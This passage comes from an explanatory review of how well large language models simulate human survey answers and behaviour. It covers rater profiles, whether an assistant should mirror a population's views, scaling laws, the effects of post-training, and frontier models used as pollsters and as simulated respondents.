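They tested the profiles on raters left out of the training data. On the four large datasets, profiles kept more than 70% of the usable information in the raters' past ratings. Demographic details added little, except on OpinionQA, where political affiliation helped a lot. Results on PRISM were too noisy for a firm conclusion.

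The 70% figure compares profiles with past ratings, so it does not mean that profiles explain 70% of the differences between people. One of the four datasets, ValuePrism, has no individual raters, so the researchers treated each value, right or duty in it as if it were a person. Predictions made from the profiles explained less than 20% of the variance in how much raters agreed on each item.

Some differences between people are simple enough for a few shared profiles to capture. For ratings of toxic language, sorting people into two groups kept 60% of the usable information, and the groups differed mainly in how sensitive they were overall. On OpinionQA, two groups kept 51%.

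People can read and correct a written profile of themselves, which is an advantage over a list of numbers. But the profile is still a guess about private beliefs, and several sets of values could explain the same ratings. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that people might write their own profiles or choose what to reveal.

### Whether a model should match the population

A synthetic sample should include prejudice, misinformation and other mistakes in their real proportions. A researcher studying housing discrimination, for example, needs simulated landlords who discriminate as often as real ones do.

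An assistant's own answers should arguably be diverse too. If millions of people ask the same model a contested question and all get the same answer, the developer's choices could influence public opinion more than any human adviser could. Sorensen and colleagues (2024) argue that AI systems should reflect the diversity of human values, and that exposure to different ideas improves deliberation.

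But matching a population is a poor way for an assistant to achieve this. Suppose 12% of people believe that vaccines cause autism. An assistant that matched this population would tell about one user in eight that they do. This would misinform those users without giving the believers a voice, since the users would be chosen at random. Prejudiced views create a similar problem even when they involve no factual claim. If a third of the population wants a minority to have fewer rights, a matching assistant would express that view to a third of its users, including members of the minority.

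Sorensen and colleagues suggest limiting the distribution to reasonable answers. But they count an answer as reasonable if a significant share of people would accept it, so a widespread prejudice would qualify unless the developer ruled it out. The developer's judgement would then decide the hardest cases. Kirk and colleagues ask whether some preferences should be excluded because they harm the person who holds them or conflict with other people's interests.

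Someone also has to choose which population to represent. This is easy for a national poll but harder for a general assistant with users in many countries. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) raises the same difficulty in discussing what it means to align a model to "the people" if they disagree. One answer is to maximise the average reward across different types of people, but this may require knowing who gave each rating, and developers often lack that information.

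A model can resolve much of the conflict by describing beliefs without endorsing them. The statement "about 12% of people believe that vaccines cause autism" can be true even though the belief is false. A pollster needs only that description, so the model doesn't have to assert that vaccines cause autism. Similarly, a model can explain how a committed opponent of assisted dying would argue without adopting the argument as its own advice.

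This separation is harder to maintain when a model writes in the first person. Someone could copy a simulated interview and share it without the label marking it as simulated. But training a model never to voice a prejudice may make it worse at estimating how common that prejudice is, as may have happened with conspiracy beliefs in SimBench. Developers who restrict which views a model endorses should therefore test separately whether it can still describe the restricted views accurately.

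## Whether larger and newer models make smaller errors

Many of the errors described so far come from models that developers have since replaced, so better models might already avoid some of them. A model can be better because its developer spent more computation on pre-training, because it is a newer release, or because it writes out more reasoning before it answers. These need separate tests, because developers usually change the training text, the amount of pre-training and the post-training together in a new release, and comparing releases cannot show which change mattered.

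The effect may also differ between groups and individuals. A larger model could estimate more precisely how many Canadians trust their government, yet be no better at predicting what a particular Canadian thinks.

### More pre-training compute

A scaling law describes how a model's error falls as its developer uses more computation. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, use the standard form

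log L = α + β log C,

where L is the loss on a task, C is the number of arithmetic operations in pre-training, and β is negative if the loss falls. Multiplying the computation by ten then always multiplies the loss by 10^β. With β at −0.25, each tenfold increase leaves 56% of the previous loss.

The researchers tested 85 models with the same architecture and source of web text, which differed only in size and amount of training. The models had 0.2 to 12 billion parameters and were trained with 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations. The same number of operations can train a small model on a lot of text or a larger one on less, so the researchers fitted the law to the best combination for each number of operations.

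| Data | What the model predicts | Variation in loss explained by compute |
|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | How a narrow demographic group in one of 17 countries and regions answered | 85% |
| Psych-101 | A participant's next choice, given their earlier ones | 97% |
| Americans' Changing Lives, a panel study | A respondent's answer in 2019, given their answers since 1986 | 88% |

The loss fell steadily on all three. The percentages measure how regular the trend was, not how large the improvement was.

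Two of the tasks concern individuals, but they provide weak evidence that more compute helps a model reproduce a particular person's behaviour more faithfully. A model can lower its loss on Psych-101 by learning how people in general respond to a reward, without getting better at telling participants apart. Ziems and colleagues did not separate these two kinds of improvement.

Models this small are poor simulators, so the researchers also evaluated 35 open base models with up to 70 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo. Most of the models date from 2022 to 2024. The researchers combined each model's results on tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming into one capability score, and checked how well that score predicted the model's loss on the human data.

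### Behaviour that gains little from size

Ziems and colleagues expect scale alone to bring little improvement on at least a third of the Psych-101 experiments. Models improved most on choices between slot machines with stable, unrelated payoffs, where people's behaviour resembles simple learning from reward. Models improved little when the payoffs of different machines were related, when participants had to remember an old task while learning a new one, and when the participants were unlike the general population.

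For seven of these experiments, the problem was that a model's loss was a poor predictor of its accuracy. A model can still improve in such cases. Suppose people choose the first of two options 55% of the time. A model that changes its forecast from 80% to 55% has become much better, but its accuracy stays at 55% because it still rates the first option as more likely. In one of the seven, compute explained 84% of the variation in loss.

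The evidence is stronger for a set of choices between gambles that Plonsky and colleagues collected in 2018, because the loss itself showed no statistically significant trend with compute. To test whether base models only needed to see some examples of the task, Ziems and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on Psych-101. The largest models were still not significantly better than the smallest on the gambles and three of the other four weakest tasks. They were significantly better on two comparison tasks that had improved with compute, so the fine-tuning could reveal a benefit of size where there was one.

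A flat trend up to 8 billion parameters does not rule out gains in much larger models. The relationship between capability and loss also varied between gambling tasks. The capability score explained 46% of the variation in loss between the open models on another large set of gambles, compared with 12% on Plonsky's. It is safer to conclude only that small models did not learn the biases in one well-known set of risky choices through increased size alone.

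### Countries with little web text

The capability score explained 60% of the variation in loss for Canadian opinions, but only 8% for Myanmar and 6% for Pakistan, probably because the training text contains less about those two countries. In a sample of one billion tokens, Ziems and colleagues counted 27,107 mentions of ten large Canadian cities, 3,627 of ten in Pakistan and 761 of ten in Myanmar. Across the countries they counted, the capability score predicted the loss better for those whose cities were mentioned more often (a rank correlation of 0.8).

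Simulations of Myanmar can still improve despite these low percentages. Among the 85 controlled models, loss for Myanmar fell as compute increased, and compute explained about 90% of the variation in loss. Those models all learned from the same source of text, whereas developers of the open models chose different texts. A developer can raise a model's general scores by adding mathematics and code, which contain nothing about Myanmar. A polling firm therefore can't assume that a model with better general scores will better simulate opinion there.

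### How far the trends can be extended

The best open model had an average KL divergence of 0.48 from the Myanmar survey results. Ziems and colleagues estimate that 83 times as much compute would bring this close to zero. Their estimate assumes that the divergence for Myanmar falls by 0.25 with each tenfold increase in compute, which gives 10^(0.48/0.25) = 83.

This calculation subtracts 0.25 from the divergence for every tenfold increase in compute. The scaling law above multiplies instead, which gives

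0.48 × 83^(−0.25) ≈ 0.16.

That would be a large improvement, but a divergence of 0.16 is not close to zero. Reaching 0.05 would take (0.48/0.05)⁴, or about 8,500, times the compute. Even if a straight line fitted the tested models better, the decline could not follow it for long. At 100 times the compute, the line would predict a divergence of −0.02, and a divergence cannot be negative.

Sampling error also limits how small the measured divergence can get. Some survey groups may have had only 30 respondents, and with that few, even a perfect model would show an average divergence of about 3/(2 × 30), or 0.05, on a question with four options. The estimate also applies a slope from small models to a much larger model trained on different text.

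Forecasting answers in the panel study looks harder. The best open model, Yi 1.5 34B, predicted 65% of the 2019 answers correctly, and Ziems and colleagues estimate that five more percentage points would require over 1,000 times the compute. Yi 1.5 34B was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens, which takes about 7 × 10²³ operations by the usual rule of six per parameter per token. That is 7,000 times the largest compute budget among the controlled models.

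They also estimate that accuracy could never exceed about 77%, a figure they get by extending a straight line to a loss of zero. But a model with zero loss would be certain of every correct answer and so 100% accurate, so the relationship cannot stay linear all the way to zero.

It would be more useful to compare the 65% with the accuracy of a rule that repeats each person's previous answer. Someone who phoned friends once a day in both 2001 and 2011 may well have given the same answer in 2019. Ziems and colleagues don't report the accuracy of such a rule, so it is unclear how much of the 65% required a language model.

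### What post-training changes

Ziems and colleagues tested only base models, while most researchers use post-trained ones. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) compared the two directly in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. The team, which includes several of Centaur's developers, assembled Psych-201, a larger successor to Psych-101. It contains about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants. They scored models by the negative log-likelihood of people's responses, as in the tests of Centaur.

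For each experiment, the researchers divided the difference between the scores of a base model and its post-trained version by the standard deviation of the scores. This gives Cohen's d, for which 0.2 is conventionally small. The average loss of fit after post-training was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to process images. The base model fit better in almost every comparison across the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families.

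The damage also varied by subject, averaging 0.06 for economic games, 0.12 for reasoning and 0.18 for psycholinguistics (the study of how people process language), according to The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models are good at language tasks because they are models of human language, and that training for correct reasoning overwrites the shortcuts people use.

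Across generations of Qwen, the base models kept improving, but the loss from instruction training grew:

| Generation | Loss of fit from instruction training (d) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

A growing gap doesn't prove that newer assistants predict people worse than older ones. If the base models improved by more than the gap grew, the newer assistants would still be better.

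Post-trained models may do worse partly because they are too certain. Suppose 60% of people choose A and 40% choose B. A base model that gives those probabilities scores 0.67. A post-trained model that raises A to 95% scores 1.23, which is much worse, although both models predict A and are right 60% of the time. Excess certainty can't explain the whole loss, because Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models were also less accurate on tasks with a fixed set of options. Post-training must therefore sometimes have changed which answer the model gave the highest probability.

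The result also depends on how the predictions were obtained. Psych-201 used token probabilities for both kinds of model, but SimBench showed that post-trained models predict populations much better when they state percentages. Psych-201 therefore shows that post-training makes a model worse at continuing the record of a person's choices, but not that the model contains less information about people. Further training can also improve the fit. Centaur, which was further trained on human choices, fitted new tasks better than its base model did (d = 0.28).

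### Personas in Psych-201

Binz and colleagues also tested whether describing the participant improved the predictions. Before each transcript, they added an invented interview containing the person's real age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire answers, where available. The effect was negligible, ranging from −0.02 to 0.02 across models, and was no larger in experiments on development, where age is known to affect behaviour.

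A persona can add little in this test, however, because the transcript already shows the model what the person did earlier in the session. Once the model has seen a participant make 50 choices between two slot machines, the participant's age may reveal little more about the next choice. The result is strong evidence against adding demographic details to a long behavioural record, but weaker evidence against using them to predict answers to a new survey question, for which the model has no such record.

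### Why the two studies are compatible

Ziems and colleagues found that base models predict people better with more compute, and Binz and colleagues found the same across successive generations of models. The two studies seem to conflict only if we assume that the result for base models also applies to assistants, which may lose some or all of the gain in post-training.

Psych-201's overall improvement is also compatible with the flat results for gambles, because an average over hundreds of experiments can rise even if some of them show no improvement. Neither study tested the strongest commercial models. The base versions of those models are private, so researchers can only measure the combined effect of everything that went into each release.

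### Frontier models as pollsters

The best evidence on current models comes from Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, published on December 1. They asked 16 models to state what percentage of a population gave each answer to a survey question. Their measure is the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would give an equally accurate estimate:

r = V / G,

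where G is the model's mean squared error and V is the average squared error from asking one random person. A model worth 50 respondents is as accurate, on average, as a poll of 50 people.

They used 961 older questions from seven survey programmes and 250 from polls conducted between October 1 and November 6, 2026, after developers had finished training the models. The table shows some of the results:

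| Model | Older questions | New polls |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9.8 | 14.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 9.6 | 14.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.2 | 21.6 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 15.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20.3 | 32.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.7 | 34.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10.5 | 16.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.7 | 32.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 23.2 | 49.1 |

Higher-tier models were more accurate. Newer releases were more accurate in OpenAI's Sol line but not in its smaller Luna line. For a yes-or-no question with a 60% to 40% split, the values for new polls correspond to a typical error of 10.5 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, 8.6 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 7.0 for Claude Fable 5.2. Even the best of these models is much less accurate than an ordinary poll of 1,000 people.

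Progress was uneven across countries, as Ziems and colleagues had predicted. The value rose from 8 respondents for OLMo-3-7B to 79 for Claude Fable 5.2 on OpinionQA's American questions, but only from 5 to 17 on Afrobarometer, which surveys African countries. Some of the American gain may come from memorisation, since the OpinionQA results are public. Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents on the General Social Survey questions, far more than on any other programme, which also suggests that its training data included some of the results.

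Averaging several models hardly helped. On the older questions, all 16 combined were equivalent to 24.8 respondents, compared with 23.2 for Fable 5.2 alone. When Fable 5.2 missed a percentage by more than five points, the second-best model erred in the same direction 93% of the time, so agreement between two leading models is poor evidence that both are right.

Stronger models did make better use of real survey results. Bang and colleagues gave the models a question's overall result and asked how each of 20 groups, such as women, young people and Republicans, had answered. With the overall result, the value of Fable 5.2's predictions rose from 27 to 163 respondents per group, and that of GPT-6 Luna's from 6 to 36. Using the overall result as the prediction for every group was worth only 15. A better model could therefore help a pollster with a good national sample more than it would help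 a pollster with no human data.

### Frontier models as respondents

Newer models did worse when they had to fill in a questionnaire as a particular person. In their audit of the Lithuanian work survey, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared the newest release in each of ten product lines with the newest one from their earlier audit. They scored each synthetic sample from 0 to 1 on how well it reproduced features of the human data, including the distributions of answers and the correlations between items.

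The newest release scored lower in eight of the ten model lines, and five of those declines were larger than sampling noise could explain. One line stayed about the same and one improved, but by no more than the noise. Claude Opus fell from 0.74 to 0.61 between versions 4.8 and 5.5. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.51, the lowest of all 47 text-writing models, although it was among the best at estimating percentages in Bang and colleagues' study.

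The size of these declines is uncertain. Most of the drop for Claude Opus came from one unreliable part of the score, which measures how one variable influences another through a third. Without that part, Opus's score fell by only 0.02, though nine of the ten model lines still declined. Three lines switched to a different size of model. The comparison uses only one survey of 263 people, and the models were set to reason as little as possible.

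Still, a difference between the two tasks would explain both results. What percentage of employees agree with a statement is a question of fact, and post-training rewards correct answers to factual questions. If the answer is 40%, a good synthetic sample needs 40 of 100 simulated employees to agree, including some whose views are extreme or badly thought out. The standard deviation of the newer models' answers was 46% of the human figure, compared with 56% for the older models, which would be expected if post-training favours moderate answers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest this cause but did not test it.

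Some errors in average answers have also persisted across several generations of models. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026), models read about a doctor who reports a colleague for billing an insurer for treatment that never took place. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 all rated the doctor's concern for others higher than people did, by 0.59 to 1.59 points on a six-point scale. They also rated the doctor's desire to harm the colleague lower than people did. Five older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, had shown the same bias. Wu and Shi used one scenario and asked the two groups of models the questions in different ways, so the study cannot show whether the bias is shrinking.

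### Newer models and individual people

There is less evidence about individuals. Ahn and colleagues found no consistent advantage for newer models, up to GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Park and colleagues' simulations predicted survey answers better with Claude Opus 5.5 than with GPT-4o, but still predicted behaviour in the economic games badly.

In the Lithuanian audit, 31 text-writing models each answered repeatedly for every employee. As forecasts of the employee's own answers, these were 41% to 104% worse than the answer frequencies of other respondents. The models came from the earlier audit, so this does not test the newest releases. The profiles also contained so little information that a newer model would have had little room to improve on those frequencies.

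### More reasoning before the answer

Extra reasoning has mostly failed to improve predictions for groups. Hu and colleagues found that it changed four models' scores on SimBench by less than 1.5 points in either direction. *Plausible but Not Valid* compared minimal and high reasoning effort in six models from 2026. With high effort, the quality of the synthetic samples rose for three models and fell for the other three, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, which dropped from 0.75 to 0.65.

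*What Would GPT Click* (2026) tested whether models could predict where people first click on a web page. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.2 and turning on reasoning raised the agreement between the models' and people's rankings of the possible targets only from 0.27 to 0.30. Because both changes were made together, this small gain may not come from the reasoning.

One reason may be that models use the extra reasoning to find the best answer instead of the one a person would give, as GPT-4o did with gambles. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) found that step-by-step reasoning made models learn better than people but left most other differences from human behaviour unchanged.

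*OmniSimulator* (2026) found little or no consistent gain from the built-in thinking mode of Qwen3 models of several sizes when predicting an individual's behaviour from a long record, and some models did worse with it. This task seems better suited to reasoning, since the model has to connect many past actions to a new choice, but the models often wrote generic justifications without working out what the particular user wanted. Reasoning did improve Kinzinger and Hartmann's digital twins, though only in correlation.

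Reasoning may help models more on tasks where people also have to work something out. In Hou's small card-sorting test, Claude models that reasoned first did far better than the open models. But the two groups also differed in size and training, so a fair test would compare the same model with and without reasoning.
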